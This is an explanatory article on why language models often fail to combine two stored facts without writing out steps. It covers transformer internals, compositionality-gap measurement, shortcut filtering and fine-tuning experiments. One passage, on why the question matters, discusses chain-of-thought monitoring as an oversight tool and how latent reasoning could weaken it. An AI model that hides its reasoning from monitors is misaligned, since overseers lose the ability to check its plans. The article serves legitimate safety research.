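# The two-hop curse: why language models that know two facts often cannot combine them without writing out the steps

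## What it takes to combine two facts in one pass

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Training teaches it many facts, in the sense that it can complete sentences that depend on them. A capable model completes "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono". The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the same two facts in sequence, and models complete it much less reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) observe that models can answer such questions by reasoning step by step but frequently fail when they must answer immediately. In the extreme case, called the two-hop curse, models that learn two invented facts from separate training documents answer the combined question no better than chance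 unless they write out the steps.

### Triples, hops and the bridge entity

The Imagine question appears in *Hopping Too Late* by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), who built 82,020 questions of this kind from Wikidata, a public database. They treat each fact as a triple made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. The question needs two triples, (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). In general form, these are (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), where e₁ is the source entity, e₂ the bridge entity and e₃ the target entity. Each retrieval of a fact is a hop.

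The question contains "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse", but not the bridge entity, "John Lennon". The model has to identify Lennon itself before it can use the fact about his spouse.

In latent composition, the model retrieves both facts internally, without writing out an intermediate step. A correct answer does not prove that the model did this. Yoko Ono's name often appears near "Imagine" in writing, so the model could have memorized the link from the song to her.

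### What happens in a forward pass

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for this kind of study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers. The vectors pass up through the layers in a fixed order, and each layer adds something to them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

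$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The other two terms are the contributions of the layer's attention ($a$) and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP ($m$). After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to produce the next one.

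Attention gives each position a weighted mix of the hidden states at that position and earlier ones. It is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. In the running example, the network has to produce the answer at the final word, "is", so attention must carry anything it retrieves at "Imagine" to that position. Geva and colleagues tested this route on single facts by blocking attention from the last position to the subject of the sentence. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%.

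The MLP works on one position at a time and behaves roughly like a lookup table. Its first matrix turns the incoming hidden state into a key, and its second matrix returns the matching value. Much of the evidence that MLPs store facts comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They fed GPT-2 a thousand factual prompts and added random noise to the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored individual parts of the computation. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They could also overwrite a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP, for instance making the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats later studies of this type as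 strong evidence that MLPs are one of the main places where models store facts.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recalling facts than the MLPs did. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is also weaker evidence that the fact is stored there than it seems, because edits can work in layers where tracing finds little effect. For the two-hop problem, whether MLPs or attention contribute more matters less than the fact that both belong to particular layers.

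Recalling even one fact uses many of a model's layers. Geva and colleagues describe three steps. First, early MLP layers add many associated attributes to the representation of the subject's last token. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Information about the relation then reaches the final position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation. To answer a two-hop question, the network must fit a second retrieval into the same pass.

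### Why the order of the layers matters

In a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 receives what layer 9 produced and cannot use anything that layer 20 computes. This is also true across positions, because attention in each layer reads the other positions' outputs from the layer below.

Balesni and colleagues consider a hypothetical network that stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and the spouse of John Lennon in layer 10. The hidden state does not represent Lennon until layer 20 has run. By then the pass is already beyond layer 10 and cannot go back to look up his spouse. If the two facts were swapped, layer 10 would supply Lennon and layer 20 could use him to find Ono.

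Layer order alone cannot explain chance-level accuracy. If a model stored facts in layers at random, the first fact would sit in an earlier layer than the second about half of the time, so a model with no other handicap should get about half of its two-hop questions right. Balesni and colleagues regard 50% as a lower bound, because a network may store some facts in more than one place.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the layer argument a formal version. They rewrite a network as a circuit of elementary operations and count the longest path that does not pass through something a person could read, such as an output token. Operations that can run side by side do not add up. A sum of $n$ numbers, for example, takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs. For a transformer with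 $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the opaque serial depth is

$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

Depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers and barely increases with the length of the text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on depth that range from 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

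Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply a stricter definition of what counts as readable. They find that depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps. Some newer designs, such as looped transformers that run the same layers more than once, would change this. Two lookups require very few steps compared with any of these figures. But the bounds only describe how much sequential computation a network has room for, and a network with enough room can still have its two facts stored in the wrong order.

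### Writing the bridge down

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, removes the ordering problem. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", those words enter the next forward pass as input at the bottom of the network. The model then has only a one-hop question about John Lennon to answer and can use every layer to answer it, so it no longer matters which of the two facts is stored in a higher layer.

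Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) state in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer can pass information from a later layer to an earlier one only through its chain of thought. Attention gives later tokens access to the hidden states of earlier ones, but the output of layer 20 can be used only from layer 21 upward. Extra tokens solve the problem only if they carry the missing information, and in the example the simplest way to do that is to write Lennon's name. Korbak and colleagues compare the written steps to working memory, where a system stores an intermediate result so that it can use it again.

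### How facts enter the weights

Models acquire most of their facts in pretraining. At each position in an enormous body of text, the network assigns a probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next. The training loss is $-\log p$, which is small when $p$ is close to 1 and large when $p$ is close to 0. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning continues in much the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers use it to teach a model invented facts, which cannot have appeared in the pretraining text. A network may learn a sentence without learning the fact in it, so Balesni and colleagues gave their models each question and answer in 30 different wordings.

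The loss depends only on the output tokens. Suppose the training data contain the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" followed by only the answer, "Yoko Ono". A network that has memorized this answer gets the same loss as one that retrieves John Lennon on the way, so the loss doesn't favour retrieval. When the reasoning is written out, the bridge entity, John Lennon, is one of the tokens to predict, so errors in that step also raise the loss.

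### Reading and changing hidden states

To find out whether a network has retrieved the bridge entity, researchers need to interpret its hidden states, each of which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The simplest method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. A transformer uses a matrix to turn its final hidden state into token probabilities, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from intermediate layers. In GPT-2 the results usually make sense. For example, after the "aut" of "autoregressive", the top prediction in the intermediate layers was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before it changed to "oregressive". The method often yields nonsense in the earliest layers, and nostalgebraist warned that it shows only some of what a hidden state contains.

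*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to describe its hidden states. The method takes a hidden state from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt designed to elicit a description. The second prompt might list a few names, each with a short explanation, and end in a placeholder "x". The inserted state replaces the one at "x", and the model then describes what it represents. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, the states from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. Those from layers 4 and 5 produced a description of a royal title, and by layer 6 the model described Diana herself. In the running example, the same procedure can show the layer at which John Lennon first becomes readable from the last token of "Imagine".

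The layers that run after the insertion can add knowledge of their own, so a description of Lennon shows that the model can get from the inserted state to Lennon, but not that the state already held all of the information. Neither method shows that the network uses the information the researcher has read.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one state with the corresponding saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this at each layer shows where that information affects the answer.

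The direction of the swap affects what a researcher can conclude. Putting a state from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while the reverse swap tests whether the answer depends on that state. The two tests can give different results, for instance when a backup component takes over from one that fails. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping one landmark for another, for example, can't identify the parts of the network that detect a question about location, because both prompts ask about one.

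### Why the question matters

Anyone who updates a model's knowledge depends on its ability to combine facts. A model that learns the name of a company's new chief executive should also give a new answer when asked where the company's chief executive was born. If it cannot combine the facts in its weights, it will repeat the news correctly but miss what follows from it. This ability also matters for oversight. Korbak and colleagues want developers to monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, which works best for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. Two-hop questions are about the smallest test of how much a model can work out without writing. Balesni and colleagues reason that if models could not answer these questions without written steps, the planning behind a serious harm would probably have to appear in the text too. It is uncertain how long that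 safeguard will last. Sheffield and colleagues note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. They consider a deeper architecture a plausible part of the cause, though the public evidence does not settle it.

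## How the compositionality gap is measured

A model that fails to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may simply not know who performed the song. Accuracy on two-hop questions cannot separate this kind of ignorance from an inability to combine facts. Researchers therefore ask the model three questions for each pair of facts: one about the first fact, one about the second, and the two-hop question itself, which it must answer immediately. They keep the pairs for which the model gets both single facts right. The compositionality gap is the share of those pairs for which it still gets the two-hop question wrong:

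$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop answer correct} \mid \text{both single facts correct})$$

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 800 of them. If it answers 480 of those 800 correctly, the gap is 1 − 480/800, or 40%. The other 200 questions do not count, even if the model gets some of them right.

Published definitions sometimes leave the denominator unclear. In this example, the model failed on 320 questions despite knowing both facts, which is 40% of the 800 questions where it knew both but 32% of all 1,000. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) define the gap as the proportion of examples on which a model gets both hops right and the composition wrong. That wording fits either figure, but the percentages they report use the smaller denominator. The smaller denominator is better for comparing models, because the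 32% would also change if the model learned more single facts without getting better at combining them.

Suppose that 100 of the 480 correct answers came from shortcuts, such as a memorized link from the song straight to Yoko Ono. If those 100 count as failures, the model composed 380 of 800 pairs and the gap rises to 52.5%. If the researcher excludes them as uninformative, the model composed 380 of the remaining 700 and the gap is 45.7%. Excluding them is more cautious, since a model that used a shortcut might also have been able to compose the facts. Both corrections require identifying which answers came from shortcuts, and most of the work on measurement since 2022 has focused on that problem.

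### The first measurements

The term comes from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022). Its test set, Compositional Celebrities, has 8,693 questions of 17 types, each combining a fact about a celebrity's birth with a second fact about the place or year. Press and colleagues chose combinations they thought unlikely to appear in training text, so that a model would have to work out the answer. Fourteen types go through the country of birth and ask for a fact such as its capital, currency, calling code or name in Urdu. The other three go through the year of birth and ask who won the Masters golf tournament or the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, or who was president of the United States. The set has relatively few bridge entities. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) counted 117 countries in the 6,547 birthplace questions they reused for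 *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*.

Tests of the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's main language models at the time, showed a gap of roughly 40% that did not shrink as the models grew. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that single-hop performance improved faster than two-hop performance. The gap can stay constant while both scores improve. If a small model knows both facts for 400 questions and answers 240, while a large one knows both for 800 and answers 480, the large model gets twice as many two-hop questions right because it knows more facts, but both have a gap of 40%, so the large model is no better at combining the facts it knows.

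This result describes models from 2022, and later model families behave differently. For example, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Their tasks also include arithmetic and translation, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the GPT-3 figure.

The "narrowing" in the title refers to a prompting method called self-ask. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and continues until it can answer the original one. For the Imagine question, it would first ask who performed the song, write "John Lennon", and then ask about Lennon's spouse. In another version, a search engine answers the follow-up questions. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three multi-hop benchmarks. Self-ask works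 by putting the bridge entity into the text, so it helps users get the right answer but does not improve the model's latent composition.

### How co-occurrence inflates scores

When two entities co-occur, meaning they appear in the same training document, a model can produce a correct answer without composition. If many documents mention Fanta and then Atlanta, training lowers the network's loss by making "Atlanta" more probable after "Fanta". The network can then answer "What is the location of the headquarters of the manufacturer of Fanta?" without retrieving the Coca-Cola Company.

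*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checked 3,000 questions with two to four hops, including the Fanta question, against Wikipedia. For more than two thirds of them, the first and last entities appeared together in at least one paragraph, and some pairs did so more than 10,000 times. Co-occurrence could not help with other questions, such as one about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country of citizenship, because the names "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never appeared together.

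Shared paragraphs show only that a shortcut was available. To find out whether models use shortcuts, Ju and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-J and Llama 2 and then asked questions that depended on them. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and the researcher changes the host to France. A model that works out the continent from the host country should now answer "Europe", but one that has memorized a direct link from the Games to Asia will still answer "Asia". Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of the failures after editing to such shortcuts, and the entities in those failures tended to co-occur more often. When they erased the neurons they associated with the shortcuts, these failures became much less common.

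They also compared the neurons that mattered for multi-hop questions with those that mattered for the corresponding single-hop questions. In GPT-J, the overlap was 2.89% for entities that often co-occurred and 3.41% for the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but this evidence is weaker because both figures are very low.

Many questions in Compositional Celebrities have possible shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that contained both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85.3%. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's birth country, which is unsurprising, since an article on a French actor is likely to mention Paris. It was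 20.5% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. Press and colleagues had not counted how often the entities occurred together when they judged which combinations were unlikely to appear in training text.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a new test set, SOCRATES, to exclude such cases. They started with well-known facts from Wikidata that are rarely combined in writing, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of a Nobel Prize in that year. They removed pairs with another obvious connection. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics, but she was also born in the United States, so a model could get the host country right by naming her birthplace. They also had two other language models guess the country from the name of a person or university alone, and removed those whose names gave it away, such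 as the University of Washington.

This left about 100,000 questions. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues searched six public training corpora instead, which together hold about 4.8 billion different documents. They looked for every listed name of the first and last entities and dropped each question whose two entities appeared together in any document. About 32,000 questions remained. Most of them had a year as the bridge entity, so they kept only a sample of those. The final set has 7,232 questions of 17 types.

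A model can still guess a popular answer. To detect this, Yang and colleagues adopted a check from Biran and colleagues. They asked each question again with the key information removed, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of a person's birth, without naming the person. If the model still gave the right answer, it may have guessed the first time too, so they excluded the question for that model. One question they dropped this way was who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born. The answer is Albert Einstein, who won the 1921 prize, but a model might well name him for any year. They also excluded responses in which the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity before its answer.

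Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and reported latent composability, which is 1 minus the gap after these exclusions. The best two were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024:

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

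The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. If country and year questions had counted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. A single compositionality gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used to measure it. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar spread with different tasks, where the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100%.

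When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it correctly answered 92.8% of the SOCRATES questions for which it knew both facts. Its performance also varied much less between questions whose bridge entity was a country and those where it was a year, so year questions are not especially hard once the model has written out the year. Telling a model to think step by step "only internally" did not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% with that instruction, even with an explicit hint to identify the bridge entity first.

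To estimate how much shortcuts inflate scores, Yang and colleagues made a second test set with almost the same mix of question types, but without filtering out shortcuts or guesses. Average composability was about three times as high on this set. Some of the difference may arise because people and universities that never share a document with the answer are probably less famous on average, and a model may be worse at combining facts about them even if it can state each one. Still, the comparison shows that an unfiltered test can make latent composition look far more common than it is.

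An undetected shortcut could have produced the high scores for countries, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search for shared documents with Google, which covers far more text than their six corpora. The stricter filter left enough country questions to evaluate five models, and the models' composability fell by an average of only 3% of its original value. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, they used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity in the hidden states and could read it more often for country questions than for year questions. Both results suggest that models do identify the country as an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues speculate that models manage this for countries and not for years because pretraining text more often combines facts about countries, but they did not test this.

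Yang and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a small open model whose developers published the training data in the order the model saw it. This let them confirm that the first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point and did not appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage of training, 12 of those only after it had learned both facts. The sample is small and the success rate is low, but the result shows that ordinary pretraining can produce some latent composition even when the first and last entities never appear together.

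### When a wrong answer is misleading

Strict filters can also make models look worse than they are. The check for guessing removes only questions the model answered correctly and keeps the ones it got wrong. If a model combined the facts properly but would also have guessed right, the filter discards a real success. Suppose the model in the earlier example had reached all 100 suspicious answers by combining the facts. The true gap would be 40%, but a researcher who set those answers aside would report 45.7%. SOCRATES scores are therefore better read as conservative estimates of how well models combine facts.

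The measured gap also depends on how the questions are worded, especially in small tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes 20 two-hop questions, each in several phrasings. One question leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B recalled all 40 single facts. It answered 12 of the two-hop questions correctly in one phrasing and 14 in another, so its gap was either 40% or 30%. Gemma-3-1B also recalled all the facts and scored 11 out of 20 with both phrasings, but it answered only nine of the questions correctly in both. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The model seems to have completed the first hop in such cases, but the gap counts them the same as answers that got the first hop wrong.

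The formula also assumes that one correct answer shows that a model knows a fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with questions about historical dates, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first. They asked about each fact in several wordings and counted it as known only if the model was right every time. This stricter rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that passed the usual test. The failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, so weak knowledge explained some of the failures but far from all. Yu and colleagues then reviewed 251 of the remaining failures and found that 28% were problems of scoring or format, in which the model's reasoning was substantially correct.

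These figures are not directly comparable with the gaps in other studies, because the models could write up to four sentences of reasoning before they answered, and comparing two dates does not involve a bridge entity. The stricter rule also leaves few cases. For the simplest questions, which involved two dates, 17 to 25 of the 30 cases remained for each of the three models with the most reliable knowledge.

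A model may even answer the single-hop question through co-occurrence. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model that learned new facts from narrative text had mostly learned which words appear together. It could answer simple questions about the facts but did poorly on two-hop questions and other reasoning tasks. The usual test would record that it knew both facts and failed to compose them. That failure belongs in the gap if knowing a fact means being able to state it when asked, but not if it means being able to use the fact for something else, because the model then never had the knowledge.

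Even careful filters can let some false successes through. A search for names misses documents that refer to an entity another way, and developers may have trained their models on text generated from databases such as Wikidata. Yang and colleagues consider such training unlikely for the models they tested, because it should have raised scores on questions involving years as well. Looking for the bridge entity inside the network is also inconclusive. When Khandelwal and Pavlick asked for the birth year of a film's director, Llama 3 often gave the right year although the logit lens showed no sign of the director's name. The model may have gone straight from film to year, or represented the director in a form the logit lens does not detect.

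When a test uses real facts, researchers can only estimate what the model saw in training. A stricter control is to fine-tune the model on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues used this approach but warn that it can produce false failures, because models normally learn facts under very different conditions.

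## The two-hop curse in facts taught by fine-tuning

If an experiment asks about invented characters, the model cannot have memorized the answers during pretraining. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of facts about such characters and reported that the models completely failed to combine them without writing out the steps. In September 2025 they revised the paper and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revision keeps the original experiments, adds one in which a model does combine two separately learned facts, and no longer uses the term "two-hop curse".

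### Invented spouses and birth cities

Each triplet in the main experiment links a character to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are strange because Balesni and colleagues picked words that are a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary, so that every answer is one token long.

The dataset had 693 triplets. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once with only the name of the city. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

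Training on the 450 complete triplets rewards the model for finding a general way to answer two-hop questions directly, and the 243 held-out triplets test whether it found one. If Russ belongs to a held-out triplet, the model has read that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, but "Russ" and "Showing" have never appeared in the same document. The model can reliably name the city where Russ's spouse was born only by combining the two facts.

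Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, for one pass through the data. The test prompts included 20 solved examples from the training data, which showed the models the expected format. When the open models had to answer immediately, they could produce only tokens that were valid answers in the test set, so bad formatting cannot explain their failures. A response that contained the bridge entity did not count as an immediate answer.

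### Chance accuracy, and why the loss is stronger evidence

All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, so they had learned the facts in a form they could use. GPT-4o did worse with written reasoning than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new knowledge. When the models had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance.

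Accuracy could miss partial success because it counts only the model's top answer. Suppose the model initially gives 200 possible cities equal probability. If training raises the right city's probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, but another city's probability is higher, accuracy on that question remains zero. The loss still falls from −ln(1/200), about 5.3, to −ln(1/20), about 3.0.

Balesni and colleagues therefore tracked the loss for Llama and Qwen during training, comparing the loss on correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones. In the shuffled set, the question about Russ's spouse might be paired with the birthplace of someone else's spouse. A model can lower both losses equally just by learning which words are cities in this fictional world, so only a difference between them would show that it knew something about Russ in particular. The two losses were nearly identical throughout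 training, which means the models did not have even a weak preference for the right city.

This evidence covers only the two open models, because Balesni and colleagues could not compute the loss on chosen answers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It also reflects only the output, so a network that retrieved Hay internally but then failed to find Hay's birthplace would produce the same loss as one that never retrieved Hay.

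Balesni and colleagues trained Llama again without the written-out reasoning, and once more on single facts alone. Its immediate answers stayed at chance both times. Its chain-of-thought answers became much worse, so the worked examples had taught it how to combine these facts in writing. Training on 450 immediate answers, in 30 wordings each, had not enabled it to combine facts about new characters internally.

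### Two remedies that failed

The order of the layers alone could not explain chance accuracy, but Balesni and colleagues also tested whether storing the first fact of each pair in lower layers than the second would help. They taught Llama the marriages by training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces by training only layers 12 to 24, and finally trained all the layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice because a network trained on only one kind of data tends to forget the rest.

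A control model went through the same stages with all layers trainable. Training in stages lowered accuracy on single facts and on chain-of-thought answers, though not to zero. Restricting which layers could change slightly reduced the loss on immediate answers, but that loss stayed close to the loss on shuffled answers, and the model still could not answer the two-hop questions.

The result makes storage order an unlikely main cause, but timing could still be a problem. The restriction controls which weights change when the model learns a fact, not the layer at which the answer becomes available. Geva and colleagues found that attention in the upper layers extracts the answer, so the model might retrieve a spouse's name too late for the second lookup even if the marriage is stored below layer 12. The last stage of training changed all the layers, so it could also have moved some of the information.

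The other remedy targeted the training loss, which does not ordinarily favour retrieving the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues added a term that does:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary loss that is lower when a chosen hidden state represents the bridge entity, and $c$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. The chosen hidden state is the output of layer 10, out of 32, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge. In the question about the performer of "Imagine", this would be the last token of the song's title.

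They tried two forms of the auxiliary loss. One applied the logit lens to the hidden state and penalized the network unless the resulting prediction was the bridge entity. The other rewarded the network when the hidden state pointed in the same direction as the bridge entity's input embedding, the vector that represents its name as it enters the network. Neither produced correct immediate answers.

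The auxiliary loss reached zero on the training questions, so the network had learned to represent the right spouse in layer 10 for the characters in the 450 complete triplets. On the held-out questions, the loss stayed close to chance. With the embedding version, for example, the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the bridge entity was at most about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The network had apparently memorized which spouse to represent for each training question. This did not carry over to the held-out characters, although the network could name their spouses when asked.

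The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network would answer correctly once it represented the bridge entity in a middle layer, because the network never did so on the held-out questions. Another limitation, noted by Balesni and colleagues, is that their auxiliary losses reward the network for representing the bridge entity but not for using it to look up another fact. A loss that rewarded both would require second-order gradients, which are difficult to compute when training is spread over many processors.

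### When both facts share a document or a prompt

Llama's accuracy on immediate answers to the held-out questions rose above chance when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document and kept everything else the same. For example, a document contained a request to describe Russ, followed by the statement that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The facts always appeared in that order because a model trained on "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A, a finding known as the reversal curse.

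When both facts appear in the same document, the model may not be combining them. Balesni and colleagues suggest that it learned a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing" because the two names appeared together. When the facts are in separate documents, the model learns to predict only "Hay" from "Russ".

The researchers also put other text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference to accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance, and facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance. Even then, the loss was lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones, so the model had learned something its top answers did not show.

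Balesni and colleagues presented the revised paper on an online forum, where one reader questioned what the model had learned in these tests. A document about Russ and three other couples mentions four cities. A model that had only learned to associate Russ with those four cities would beat chance over the whole test set, and its loss would fall. The reader argued that the right comparison is with a model that picks randomly among the cities in the document. Balesni and colleagues agreed that they should have made it, and were sympathetic to the view that success with shared documents does not count as true reasoning.

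The reader later reran the test with three other couples and got about 25% accuracy in one run, compared with roughly 5% in the paper, which averages three runs. A model that always recalled the right document and then picked one of its four cities at random would also score 25%, so this score is not enough to show real composition, as the reader thought it did. It would be more informative to count how often the model names the right city and how often it names another city from the same document, as the reader had proposed. The rerun does show how much the result depends on chance variation between training runs.

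Llama also beat chance when both facts were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues tested this on the model without fine-tuning, giving it the facts about 11 couples in random order before asking the question. The network does not have to retrieve anything from its MLPs here, because attention can access both sentences directly. Llama can therefore answer a question of this form without writing out the steps, and its difficulty is in combining facts stored in its weights.

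### One invented fact and one familiar fact

In all of these experiments, the model learned both facts by fine-tuning, so the results cannot show whether it has trouble combining facts in general or only facts learned this way. The revised paper addresses this with semi-synthetic pairs, in which only one fact is invented. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. In one dataset, each person has a favourite programming language, and Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's is Scala. Llama had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so the researchers could ask it who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language.

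Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B separately on each dataset, with 20 passes through the invented facts and no two-hop examples. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the familiar ones. Across 63 types of two-hop question, it answered about 20% correctly without chain of thought, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled ones. Since no text could have linked a fictional person to Odersky, they regard this as definitive evidence that language models can compose facts latently.

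The 20% is calculated over all questions, including many for which Llama did not know the familiar fact. If all its correct answers came from pairs where it knew both facts, it combined the facts in about 31% (20/65) of those pairs, a compositionality gap of roughly 69%. This is only an estimate from averages, and results varied widely by type of entity.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran the semi-synthetic test again with a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Shi also applied the two auxiliary losses to it:

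| Two-hop accuracy without chain of thought | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the embedding loss | 17% | 11% |
| With the logit-lens loss | 22% | 20% |
| Familiar fact alone, with the real entity named | 67% | 66% |

The low but real success rate therefore holds for a second model family. The auxiliary losses helped modestly at best, even though the model had learned the second fact in pretraining.

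It is unclear why semi-synthetic pairs work at all. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of paraphrases did not account for the difference. They suspect that a network that has learned "Hay" as an answer may not represent Hay in a form it can use to look up the next fact, but they have no good explanation for why the same problem does not block the semi-synthetic pairs.

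One forum reader suggested that the familiarity of the bridge entity matters. Scala appears in many texts and in many different relations, whereas Hay appears only as someone's spouse and as someone born in Showing. The model may therefore not have formed a single concept of Hay that connects the two facts. About six months later, the reader tested a related idea with a matching game in which each set contains one item from each of several categories, such as countries, colours and animals. The model learns some of the links, such as those from countries to animals, and then has to infer others.

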